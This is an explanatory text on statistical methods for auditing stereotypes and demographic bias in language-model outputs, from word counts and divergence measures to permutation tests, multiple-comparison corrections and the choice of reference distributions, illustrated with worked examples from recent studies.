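Baumler and Daumé review research on AI advice, which has produced mixed results. In one study of child welfare screening, a model's recommendations narrowed the gap between decisions about black and white children. In another, people matched biographies to occupations with help from a gender-biased model. With one type of model, the combined decisions were less biased than those of either the people or the model alone, and with a simpler type they were more biased. In a third, people bid on rental houses with advice from a biased model, and explanations of that advice made their bids more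 biased against black hosts. The effect disappeared once the advice stopped. These were short experiments, so they provide little evidence about people who read the same stereotypes in AI-written text every day for years.

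## How distributional analysis finds associations in generated text

Counting words is the simplest kind of distributional analysis. A researcher collects many texts from a model, lists the words that refer to each group, such as "she" and "mother" for women, and counts how often they appear, alone or alongside words for jobs and traits. In more open-ended methods, the researcher compares everything the model wrote, so no list of jobs and traits is needed.

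### Counting words from a list

Demographic representation measures how often a model mentions each group. Let C(x, y) be the number of times the word x appears in the text y. The count for group g is

N(g) = Σ C(x, y), summed over every text y and every word x that refers to g

The researcher divides each group's count by the total for all groups, then compares the resulting shares with a reference distribution, often equal shares. This works best when the prompt doesn't specify a group, as in "Write a story about a chief executive". It doesn't work for the job-matching software, because the auditor supplied 100 women and 100 men, so the shares are equal whatever the software recommends.

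Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, sets out two measures that also count the stereotyped words. The co-occurrence bias score, which Bordia and Bowman introduced in 2019, compares groups a and b over a list W of such words:

co-occurrence score = (1 ÷ |W|) × Σ log [P(w | a) ÷ P(w | b)], summed over every word w in W

Here P(w | a) is the probability that w appears with words for group a. A score of zero indicates balance, and a positive score means that the listed words are more associated with group a.

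Opposite stereotypes can cancel out here too. Suppose the software's recommendations are short texts in which "clerical" is 3.33 times as likely for women as for men (a logarithm of 1.20) and "executive" is 0.22 times as likely (a logarithm of −1.50). The average is −0.15, which looks close to balanced. A researcher who uses this score should either list only words that the stereotype links with the same group or report each word separately.

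The stereotypical associations score, which Liang and colleagues introduced, avoids the problem. For each listed word, the researcher takes the texts that contain it, calculates each group's share of the references in those texts, and measures how far the shares are from the reference distribution. The score is the average distance:

stereotypical associations = (1 ÷ |W|) × Σ TVD(group shares for w, reference shares)

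Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Women account for 77% of the clerical recommendations and 18% of the executive ones. The distances from equal shares are 0.27 and 0.32, so the score is 0.29. Bouchard gives the scale as 0 to 1, but with two groups and equal reference shares the score can't exceed 0.5, so 0.29 is more than half the maximum.

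Counts like these can mislead. If a story about a nurse repeatedly calls a doctor "he", those references add to the male count for "nurse". The results also depend heavily on the prompts. When Bouchard tested five models on five sets of prompts, fairness results varied far more between prompt sets for the same model than between models, so a company learns little about its own use of a model from a score on someone else's prompts. Bouchard, who works for the American pharmacy and health insurance company CVS Health, has released free software that calculates the scores on a company's own prompts. Another free package is *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025).

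### Comparing whole distributions

Total variation distance can also compare two groups with each other, which removes the need for a reference distribution. These are the software's recommendations again, as percentages:

| Recommendation | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical post | 50% | 15% | 32.5% |
| Executive post | 10% | 45% | 27.5% |
| No post | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The distance is ½ × (0.35 + 0.35 + 0) = 0.35, whereas the difference in demographic parity was 0. The software would have to change 35 of the women's 100 recommendations to give women the same mix as men.

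This number bears directly on the argument that an auditor who finds no gap has merely picked the wrong outcome. Total variation distance equals the largest parity gap that any choice of outcome could produce:

TVD = max over all sets of outputs B of |P(B | a) − P(B | b)|

An auditor who calculates the total variation distance (TVD) doesn't have to guess which outcome matters, but someone still has to sort the outputs into categories. The TVD also determines how accurately a person could guess someone's sex from the recommendation alone. If the groups are the same size, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TVD) ÷ 2, which is 67.5% here, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

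Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the same kind of difference in units of information. Let P and Q be the distributions for women and men, and M their average, which is the "Everyone" column. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

where each sum runs over the three recommendations. The sums are 0.165 for women and 0.152 for men, so the divergence is about 0.16 bits. One bit would mean that a recommendation always revealed the person's sex, and zero would mean that it gave no clue. Unlike a ratio between two groups, the divergence stays finite when one group never receives some kind of output.

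Neither number identifies the jobs involved, and both would be the same if the software reversed the stereotype by sending women to executive posts and men to clerical ones. To find the source of the difference, a researcher can calculate the lift of each pairing, which is how many times more often an attribute appears for one group than in the outputs overall:

lift(a, b) = P(B = b | A = a) ÷ P(B = b)

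A is now the group, and B is the attribute in the output. The lift is 0.45 ÷ 0.275 = 1.64 for men and executive posts, and 1.54 for women and clerical posts.

Lift has a ceiling that depends on the size of the group. With two equal groups, the overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates:

P(executive) = ½ P(executive | man) + ½ P(executive | woman) ≥ ½ P(executive | man)

The lift for men therefore can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if the software recommends no women for executive posts. An auditor who reported only lifts above 2 would find nothing here or in any other comparison of two equal groups. In general, the maximum lift is 1 divided by the group's share of the outputs, so a group that makes up a tenth of them can have a lift of up to 10.

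### Divergence in generated profiles

Wang and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence to score the invented profiles in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made nearly all the men engineers. For each trait, such as religion, they compared every pair of groups and kept the largest divergence for sex, for ethnicity and for age. The score is the average of the three:

stereotype score = [max JS(sex) + max JS(ethnicity) + max JS(age)] ÷ 3

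GPT-4o mini scored 0.69 for religion when the prompt stated the person's identity. It described every Hispanic person as Christian and 98% of the Asian people as Buddhist. The median sentiment was 0.11 for both sets of profiles, so comparing medians would have missed this difference. Comparing selection rates would not have helped either, because none of the religions counts as a favourable outcome.

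The results were very different when only a name indicated ethnicity. The four models made 72% to 82% of the people with "white" names Jewish, and 40% to 50% of those with "black" names Muslim. The choice of names probably explains much of this. Wang and colleagues took the most ethnically distinctive names from records of babies in New York City, where many distinctive white names are likely to come from Orthodox Jewish families. Llama 3.1 made 24% of the people with white names rabbis. The outputs did differ between the two sets of names, but an auditor would be mistaken to take this as evidence of how the models portray white people in general.

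A low score can mean that a model gives almost everyone the same answer. With stated identities, GPT-4o mini scored only 0.04 for politics because it made at least 82% of every group liberal. Such uniformity may also be a problem, but detecting it requires comparing the outputs with an outside standard.

Merging categories can also lower the score. In profiles based on names, GPT-4o mini described 60% of the men as homosexual and 33% as bisexual, while it described 89% of the women as bisexual and none as homosexual. The divergence between the sexes is about 0.40 bits for these answers. Wang and colleagues grouped homosexual and bisexual people together to match population surveys, which reduces the divergence to about 0.003 bits. The published score of 0.053 must come from the grouped answers, because 0.40 bits for sex alone would have raised the average to at least 0.13.

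The score excludes occupation because the models could write in any job, whereas they chose the other traits from a short list. The difference in the share of engineers alone means that the total variation distance between the occupations of the men and women Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated is at least 0.73.

### Finding the words that set a group apart

Comparing free text requires a method that doesn't depend on categories. Cheng and colleagues based theirs on markedness, a concept from linguistics. Speakers tend to leave a default unstated and to label departures from it. American writers, for example, mention race more often when a person isn't white. Cheng and colleagues therefore treated "white" and "man" as the unmarked groups and looked for words that set the other groups apart.

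They collected 2,700 personas from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself". They then calculated how much each word's odds differed between a marked group and an unmarked one. If a word makes up y of the n words written about a group, the comparison is

log-odds ratio = log [y_a ÷ (n_a − y_a)] − log [y_b ÷ (n_b − y_b)]

Rare words can produce extreme ratios by chance, so the researchers adjusted the counts using the word's frequency in the other personas. They then divided the ratio by its standard error to get a z-score and kept words that scored above 1.96. Without the adjustment, a word that appears 40 times in 10,000 words about one group and 10 times in 10,000 about another has a z-score of about 3.9. If the counts were 4 and 1 instead, the ratio would be almost the same but the z-score would be only about 1.2, so the researchers would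 discard the word. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word had to score above 1.96 in comparisons with both white people and men.

This is how they found the flattering words, such as "resilience" for black women, that the sentiment scores had missed. The lists also show that the models described people from the default groups as individuals and others largely in terms of their group, a difference that no single outcome captures. The words that distinguished white personas were mostly plain physical ones, such as "blue", "blond" and "freckles". Those for other ethnic groups included "culture", "heritage" and "proud", and the list for nonbinary people was largely about gender itself, with words such as "identity", "norms" and "expectations".

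Some words suggested an attempt to correct stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for black people. Cheng and colleagues argue that mentioning a quality only for people who have historically lacked it still defines them by their group, even though an auditor with a list of favourable traits would count it as progress. They suspect that OpenAI's training to reduce bias produced these words, but they could not check this.

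To check the method, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a persona's group after removing explicit references to gender, race and ethnicity. It was right 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. The personas therefore differed in much more than their labels, though some of the differences are harmless, such as "curly" for black people's hair. The statistics only identify differences, so the researchers used research on history and the media to decide which were stereotypes. Their interpretation covers only American stereotypes in English.

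### Searching 650,000 stories

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, May 2026) searched much more broadly. It compared attributes of a story's main character rather than words. The 19 attributes include religion, income, housing and professional field, and they have 79 possible values in total, such as "Muslim" or "renter".

Each prompt fixes one of 79 values and one of 36 scenarios, which range from having a family dinner to robbing a grocery store. Native speakers translated the resulting 2,844 prompts, giving versions in 10 languages. The researchers gave every prompt to 23 models and collected about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words each. The prompts ask for the character's age, ethnicity, religion and other circumstances, which an ordinary story might leave out, so the experiment shows which traits a model picks when it has to pick some. It does not measure how often people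 encounter stereotypes in everyday use.

Three small language models then read each story and filled in the character's attributes. The researchers kept the majority answer and recorded "unknown" if the three disagreed or the story gave no clear evidence. They checked 30 stories in English and French by hand. The automatic answers matched theirs 86.5% of the time and contradicted them 4.8% of the time, and in the remaining cases the answer was "unknown". They did not do this check in the other eight languages.

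For each model, the researchers built a contingency table for every pair of attributes. One such table has a row for each religion that the prompts specified and a column for each professional field that the model chose, with the number of stories in each cell. They tested the tables at two levels:

1. Across the whole table, they asked whether the character's field depended on religion at all. They required a statistically significant result and a minimum value of Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1. The minimum was 0.3 ÷ √(k − 1), where k is the smaller of the numbers of rows and columns. With six religions and eleven fields, it is 0.13.
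2. Within the tables that passed, they asked which cells were responsible. They kept a pair, such as Jewish characters with jobs in finance, if it appeared significantly more often than it would if the attributes were unrelated and had a lift of at least 2.

They did this once for all languages together and once for each language, and found 1,580 different associations. To avoid deciding for themselves which were harmful, they recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom. Each person rated 50 associations from 1 to 5 on whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association, and the researchers called it harmful if the median rating was at least 4.

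### What the stories had in common

Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. They made up about 15% of all the associations, since each model also produced around 200 that the raters considered benign, such as older people being retired. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, had 38 despite a near-perfect 99.7% on BBQ. These are some of the associations that the raters judged harmful:

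| Trait in the prompt | Trait the model added | Models (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Job in the arts | 23 |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 |
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 |
| Jewish | Job in business, finance or law | 9 |
| Woman | Administrative or support job | 3 |

Screening the stories one at a time would miss these patterns, because a single story about a Jewish banker is unobjectionable. A disparity metric would miss the pattern in the third row because the prompt specified only a job and the model chose the religion, so an auditor would have no two groups to compare. More models linked the job and the religion when the prompt specified the job than when it specified a Jewish character.

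About a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, according to the main results, although an appendix gives a fifth. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models inherited these shared associations from similar training data. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models with higher ratings on a public leaderboard had slightly more harmful associations (a correlation of 0.48). Stronger models may write more detailed stories, which would leave more traits to test.

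The cut-off for lift affects which stereotypes can appear in the results. If groups are equally common, the cut-off is harder to reach when there are fewer of them. With three genders, women must get administrative jobs at four times the average rate for men and non-binary people to reach a lift of 2. With six religions, one religion needs only 2.5 times the average rate for the others. This may be one reason why only three models linked women with administrative work. However, the published list links urban characters with ages 30 to 44 in 21 models. If urban and rural characters were equally common, a lift of 2 would require that no rural character be that age, so either the groups were unbalanced or the researchers did not apply the cut-off to every pair.

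The counts also depend on what the raters considered harmful. The raters gave one of the highest average ratings (4.29) to a link between living in a city and having no children, and one of the lowest (1.57) to a link between being a child and being homeless. They saw each pair of traits as a statement, without any of the stories. Each pair also received only about eight ratings, so one or two people can change the median. The total of 20 to 45 per model is therefore a rough estimate, but the individual associations do not depend on the raters.

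All the raters lived in the UK, and 90% were white. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country because people from different cultures would have disagreed more, and they acknowledge that British raters may not recognize stereotypes from elsewhere. Most of the researchers work for Giskard AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems and could benefit from evidence that existing tests are inadequate. They have published the stories, ratings and code, so others can repeat the analysis with different raters.

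### Differences between languages

About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost exclusively in languages the models connected with developing countries. Other associations appeared in all ten languages, including one between women and administrative support jobs. A company that tested its model only in English would miss many of the stereotypes that customers might read in other languages.

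The language of the prompt also changed where the characters came from. Across all the models, among characters whose origin was clear, 80% of those in Portuguese and 67% of those in Spanish came from Latin America, while 78% of those in Ukrainian came from Europe. These shifts affect lift, because a Hindi prompt leads to more South Asian characters and so raises the overall rate in the denominator. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore dropped the cut-off for lift when they compared languages, and relied on statistical significance and the strength of the association in the whole table.

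They also tried to reduce the stereotypes by adding an instruction to the prompts. Asking for a story with "a focus on fairness and objectivity" left the number of harmful associations unchanged at 94. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced it to 81. That drop could be due to chance, but the drop in all associations, from 393 to 327, was highly significant.

Finally, the researchers asked the same 23 models to rate how harmful the associations were. The models' average ratings correlated moderately with people's (0.62), but the models underestimated the harm of associations involving income, education, religion and immigration status, and slightly overestimated it for gender. Many of the harmful associations in the stories involved income and education, so a company that used a model to screen its own output would be relying on the model where its ratings were least reliable.

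### How uniform a group looks

Entropy measures how varied a model's portrayal of a group is. If p is the share of a group's outputs that give a particular answer, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the answers

Entropy is zero if every member of the group gets the same answer, and 3 bits if eight answers are equally common. Jensen–Shannon divergence is calculated from entropy. For two groups of equal size, it is the entropy of all the outputs together minus the average of the two groups' entropies. In the job-matching example, the divergence is 1.57 − 1.41 = 0.16 bits.

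Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, measured variety within groups and differences between them. They used inkblots and abstract art, which have no agreed meaning that a model could have learned. They asked 300 people to look at some of the images and name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. They recruited 300 more people for each of five pairs of groups, such as women and men or Republicans and Democrats, and asked them to predict what members of each group would say. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks. For the first task, the researchers gave the models an identity, such as "You are a Republican".

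Both models gave less varied answers than people did, for every group and in both tasks. A parity metric can't detect this uniformity, because if a model gave the same few answers for women and men, every gap between the two groups would be zero.

To measure the differences between groups, Zhao and colleagues had a language model guess from the words alone which of the two groups an answer belonged to. Chance is 50%. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, its accuracy across the five pairs of groups was as follows:

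| Source of the answers | Answering as oneself or in character | Predicting a group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49–60% | 65–78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51–77% | 85–99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 60–81% | 79–97% |

People in different groups saw much the same things in the images, but they expected the groups to differ. The models predicted much larger differences than people expected. The judge could tell GPT-4o mini's predictions for introverts from those for extroverts 99.9% of the time. This accuracy implies that the two sets of predictions barely overlapped, with a total variation distance close to the maximum of 1.

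Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination" because the predicted differences matched neither what people said nor what the models said in character. A disparity metric could compare a model's predictions for two groups, but it would not show whether the groups differed; the researchers needed people's own answers to determine that.

The comparison has weaknesses. Before making predictions, people read a false statement that research had found significant differences between the groups, which probably led them to exaggerate. The judge was also one of the models under test. With Llama as the judge, accuracy on predictions about women and men was 71% for GPT-4o mini and 64% for people, a gap of 7 percentage points. In the original comparison, the figures were 85% and 75%, a gap of 10 points. Both models are small and old by current standards.

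Comparing hundreds of people with one model that answers the same prompt repeatedly may also seem unfair. To address this, the researchers showed GPT-4o mini a person's real answers to three images and asked it to predict that person's answer to a fourth. The model's answers became more varied but still varied less than people's.

The judge could tell Republican answers from Democratic ones only 50.5% of the time when GPT-4o mini answered as a Republican or a Democrat, but 90.4% of the time when the model predicted what Republicans and Democrats would say. Testing the model only through role-play would have shown almost no sign of a political stereotype.

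## Separating a real group difference from chance, and choosing the comparison

A judge that guesses at random which of two groups an answer came from will be right half the time on average, but over 200 guesses its accuracy will usually land between 43% and 57%. Any measure of the difference between two sets of outputs fluctuates in the same way, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Before interpreting a difference, an auditor has to work out how large a difference chance could produce. The auditor also has to choose what to compare the outputs with, and that choice can reverse the conclusion even with unlimited data.

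### Why two samples always differ

Suppose a model makes half of its characters engineers, whether they are women or men. An auditor reads two stories about women and two about men, then calculates the gap between the groups' shares of engineers:

| Gap | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 3/8 |
| 50 points | 4/8 |
| 100 points | 1/8 |

The average gap is 37.5 percentage points even though the model has no bias, because taking the absolute value counts errors in both directions as disparity. If the auditor kept the sign, gaps in favour of men and of women would cancel out over many repetitions. Taking absolute values is one source of the overstatement that Lum and colleagues found in common summaries of group differences. Their proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that E|X| is at least |E(X)|.

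Larger samples reduce the average gap slowly. With 100 stories per group it is still 5.6 points, and halving it takes four times as many stories. Finer categories increase the differences that arise by chance. If a model ignores sex and chooses evenly among ten jobs, two samples of 100 stories will have a total variation distance of about 0.17 on average. With 100 equally common jobs, the average distance will be about 0.52, more than half the maximum.

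Researchers often calculate a margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the data they already have. Lum and colleagues show that this adds random variation to the variation already in the original sample, so the intervals miss the true disparity far more often than they should. Their corrected estimate of the variance between groups subtracts both sources of variation.

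### Comparing a group with itself

A within-group baseline shows how much outputs differ when the group stays the same. In the job-matching example, the total variation distance between women and men was 0.35. Two samples of 100 women from the same software would differ by about 0.07 on average, and two samples of 100 men by about 0.08. The difference between the sexes is therefore four or five times what chance would usually produce.

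*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses a different baseline for decisions. For each case description, it compares one targeted swap, such as a new name, with 20 control versions that make random word substitutions of equal length in the same part of the text. This separates sensitivity to the name from sensitivity to any change of wording. Under the published rule, an effect is systematic if the targeted swap has a larger effect than the average control in more than 55% of cases. But this can happen only in cases where the swap changes the decision, so a name that changed 40% of decisions would fail the test even if random words changed none.

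### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The auditor randomly reassigns the group labels among the outputs many times, recalculating the gap each time. The p-value is the share of these shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

With four stories per group, the auditor can do this by hand. Suppose three of the four men and one of the four women are engineers, a gap of 50 percentage points. There are 70 ways to divide eight stories into two groups of four, and 34 of them give a gap of 50 points or more. The p-value is 34/70, or 0.49, so the gap is no evidence of bias. If all four men and none of the women were engineers, only 2 of the 70 divisions would give a gap that large, and the p-value would be 0.03.

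The auditor must shuffle labels only among answers that are otherwise comparable. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, tests whether background text about a recent conflict changes a model's answers compared with neutral text. It shuffles the "conflict" and "neutral" labels 10,000 times, but only within each prompt, so that differences between prompts don't count as effects of the text.

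Repeated outputs can also make a sample look larger than it is. If an auditor collects 1,000 stories for each of five male and five female names, the comparison of women and men still has a sample of only ten names. If each story is counted as an independent observation, one odd name could make a trivial difference look highly significant. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has about 2 billion data points and avoids this error by averaging each named entity's scores before any test.

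Even a correct shuffle may test the wrong hypothesis, as *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows for combinations of identities. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference group, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add up, a Muslim woman will be √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, further than either effect alone would put her. Many audits would report this as a special bias against Muslim women. Shuffling all the identity labels doesn't prevent this mistake, because it also removes the separate effects of sex and religion, and so tests whether identity has any effect rather than whether the combination has an effect beyond the two separate ones.

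Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets with separate effects but no combined ones, and tested 738 pairs of identities in each. The usual method wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset. Their own method, which predicts each pair's result by adding the separate effects and then tests only the remainder, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. When they planted combined effects, their method found 84% of them, while the usual criterion found 32% even with a corrected shuffle. The new method did worse on answers rounded to a questionnaire scale, with at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets against a target of 5%. On 13 real models answering questions about invented Indian people, it flagged 3.0% of pairs, compared with 7.1% for the usual criterion.

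### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who ran 738 tests at the usual 5% level would expect about 37 false positives if no group differences existed. This matters most for open-ended searches, which may test every word or every pair of traits. Two common corrections are Holm–Bonferroni, which limits the chance of any false positive, and Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

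Both begin by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Here is how they treat five tests:

| Word | p-value | Holm–Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| leader | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| proud | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| tired | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| tall | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, an auditor would report four words. Holm–Bonferroni works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its limit, which leaves "gentle" and "leader". Benjamini–Hochberg finds the last p-value within its limit and keeps everything up to that point, so it also keeps "proud". Holm–Bonferroni is stricter, which makes it the better fit for a formal accusation, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for leads that someone will check later.

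The auditor has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *MIRAGE* applies Holm–Bonferroni separately to 72 tests of violent content and 96 tests of decisions. *When Names Change Verdicts* applies Benjamini–Hochberg to all 330 of its tests together. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrects for the number of words within each comparison but not across models, metrics or its nine subject areas, so it treats patterns across areas as descriptive only.

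### Comparing the meaning of whole answers

Word counts can miss differences in advice that uses similar vocabulary. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, propose a method called FiSCo that combines a comparison of meaning with a within-group baseline. It has four steps:

1. Collect the same number of answers for each group, using prompts that differ only in a name or age.
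2. Have a language model split every answer into separate claims, such as "she should take a master's degree in computer science".
3. Compare two answers by checking whether each claim in one follows from the other. In the default setting, their similarity is the share of claims that do, from 0 to 1.
4. Test whether answers from different groups are less similar than answers from the same group.

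The test statistic is

FiSCo = (mean similarity between groups − mean similarity within groups) ÷ standard error

In one example, the first sentence describes a female software engineer who plans a master's degree in computer science, and the second describes a male mechanical engineer who plans one in engineering management. Their similarity score is 0.95 out of 1 on BERTScore, a popular measure, because the wording is close, but 0.27 on the claim-based measure.

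To test the whole method, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write sets of ten answers, two sets for one invented person and a third for a different person. A good method should find no difference between the first two sets and a difference between either of them and the third. Accuracy, averaged over both kinds of comparison, was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FiSCo | 0.70 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.67 |
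| Embedding similarity | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual sentiment bias | 0.61 |
| Toxicity | 0.51 |
| FairPair | 0.50 |

Guessing would score 0.50. The toxicity measure almost never found a difference, since the answers contained nothing offensive, while FairPair found one nearly everywhere. FiSCo scored highest overall, but embedding similarity scored slightly higher on gender alone (0.73 against 0.70). The people being compared also differed in more than their group. In one case, the woman was a recent graduate and the man had over ten years' experience, so a method could succeed without detecting anything about sex.

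FiSCo also reported a difference in 33% to 37% of comparisons between two sets of answers for the same person, whereas a test at the 5% level should do so in about 5%. This is probably because the test treats its 190 similarity scores as independent, although they come from only 20 answers. Each answer appears in 19 scores, so one unusual answer affects all 19. Shuffling the group labels of whole answers and recalculating the statistic would avoid this error.

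When Xu and colleagues applied FiSCo to nine models, all now outdated, it flagged between 5% of prompts (Claude 3 Sonnet on gender) and 37% (Mistral 7B on race). These rates are weak evidence of how biased the models were, because the false-alarm rate in the controlled test was about as high as the top figure.

Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, measure variation within and between groups separately. Their groups are the people asking, who may phrase the same question differently. For a task t, a group g, a phrasing X and an answer Ŷ, the measures are

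sensitivity of group g = H(Ŷ | X, t, g)

difference between g and g′ = d(P(Ŷ | t, g), P(Ŷ | t, g′))

H is the entropy of the answers when the phrasing is fixed, and d is a distance such as Jensen–Shannon divergence. They should be considered together because groups whose answers vary more will seem to differ more from other groups by chance.

When a language model predicted people's incomes, its sensitivity was 0.28 and its accuracy 60% on questions phrased as if by a black woman, compared with 0.04 and 70% on questions phrased as if by a white woman. But another language model wrote the phrasings, and the published example for a black woman is a caricature that begins "Hey girl". It omits the age, job and education of the man whose income is being predicted, which the version phrased as if by a white man includes, and it ends with the writing model's refusal to use stereotypes. The predicting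 model may have had less information to use. The measures are sound, but these results are weak evidence of how real black women phrase questions or what answers they get.

### Varying the attribute as well as the group

A difference can be real and still point the wrong way. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, examine tests that swap the group in a sentence and check which version a model finds more likely. They give these average log-probabilities for the end of each sentence in Llama 3.1 8B, where a number closer to zero means more likely:

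| Group | "are good at math" | "are bad at math" |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |

Comparing only the sentences about being good at maths gives a preference for girls of 0.33, the opposite of the usual stereotype. But the sentences about being bad at maths show an even stronger preference for girls, of 0.48. The model can't sensibly associate girls with both, so much of the preference must come from something else, such as a general tendency to assign higher probability to these endings after "Girls".

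Subtracting one comparison from the other removes that tendency:

(−3.15 + 2.82) − (−3.26 + 2.78) = +0.15

The positive result links boys with being good at maths, so the apparent direction has reversed, but the association is very weak. These figures imply that if the model had to choose between the two endings, it would pick "good" 53% of the time for boys and 49% for girls. Stepanova and colleagues also propose a score based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the attribute. By that score, the association is about 0.001 bits out of a possible 1.

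Across nine versions of language models and four languages, the models preferred the same group for both an attribute and its opposite in 17% to 30% of stereotypes. A weakness of the improved scores is that they depend on wording. When the researchers split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two random halves, the two resulting rankings of stereotypes by strength had a correlation of only 0.6 to 0.7.

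The same problem exists in generated text. If a model mentions maths more often in stories about girls, both "good at maths" and "bad at maths" may have a lift above 1 for girls. An auditor who checked only one of these phrases could report that the model stereotypes girls as good at maths or as bad at it, depending on which phrase they chose.

### One occupation, several verdicts

Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about American chief executives and makes 42% of them women. Whether that is too many or too few depends on the reference distribution:

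| Reference | Women | Verdict on 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Current US chief executives | 33.0% | 9 points too high |
| US population | 49.8% | 8 points too low |
| Equal shares | 50.0% | 8 points too low |
| A publisher's stated aim | 40–60% | Acceptable |

The margin of error for 1,000 stories is about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the first three verdicts. The fourth is less certain because 42% is only 2 points above the bottom of the publisher's range. With 100 stories, the margin would be about 10 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out any of the four references. Population shares and equal shares are nearly the same for sex, but not for most other traits. If 2% of a country's people follow one of its five religions, equal shares would mean that 20% of the characters follow it.

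The first three reference figures come from *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), which asked six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create an American chief executive 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Those shares exceed every reference in the table, but the smallest excess ranges from 17 to 44 percentage points depending on the reference. One could also argue that fiction needs no target.

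Zheng and colleagues argue that an evaluator must justify a target instead of just picking one. They break the choice into four decisions, which for the chief executives go as follows:

1. What is the evaluation about? It concerns characters invented for a general audience, not a simulation of the workforce.
2. Whose representation counts? The prompt names the United States, so it is the people who live there.
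3. How much weight does each person get? Without a reason to do otherwise, everyone counts equally.
4. Which data and categories measure this? Population statistics do, and they give 49.8% women.

The second decision is the most open to dispute. Zheng and colleagues reject current chief executives as the reference because barriers to education and promotion partly determine who gets the job, and a story can portray the job accurately without copying those results. They accept that workforce figures would be right for a simulation or a historical reconstruction. They also admit that they assume a country's residents are the relevant public, which the prompt doesn't establish.

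One objection to giving each group an equal share is that the result depends on the choice of categories. With five religions, Christians would get 20% of the characters. Splitting Christians into Catholics and Protestants would make six categories and raise the Christian total to 33%.

To see how much the choice of comparison matters, the researchers collected 51,840 outputs covering 12 places and six roles. For race, religion and sexual orientation, the models' average divergence from population shares was 0.51 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance alone would produce about 0.03 at most. Using equal shares instead of population shares changed the divergence for an individual combination of place, role and trait by 0.28 to 0.36 on average. Depending on the tolerance, 13% to 40% of combinations changed from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse. The prompts told the models to state each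 trait, so these results don't show what models write without that instruction. Outputs that matched the chosen shares exactly could still contain stereotypes, for instance if all the women were timid.

### Verdicts that depend on the prompt

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that such choices are the main reason fairness failures in generative models persist. Developers have many techniques for reducing bias, but researchers test them in such different ways that nobody can tell which ones work.

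Their evidence includes an audit of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote about Christian and Muslim women and men. They counted texts with stereotyped keywords and took the rate for the worst-affected of the four groups:

| Type of text | Highest rate |
|---|---|
| Story | 23% |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Human resources memo | 4% |

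An auditor who flagged anything above 5% would pass the model on the memos and fail it on everything else. The different verdicts on memos and job applicants could easily be due to chance, because they depend on a difference of five texts, with 200 texts per group for each type. When the audit was repeated with the same prompts and new random seeds, the overall rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. The gap between stories and memos is much too large to be due to chance.

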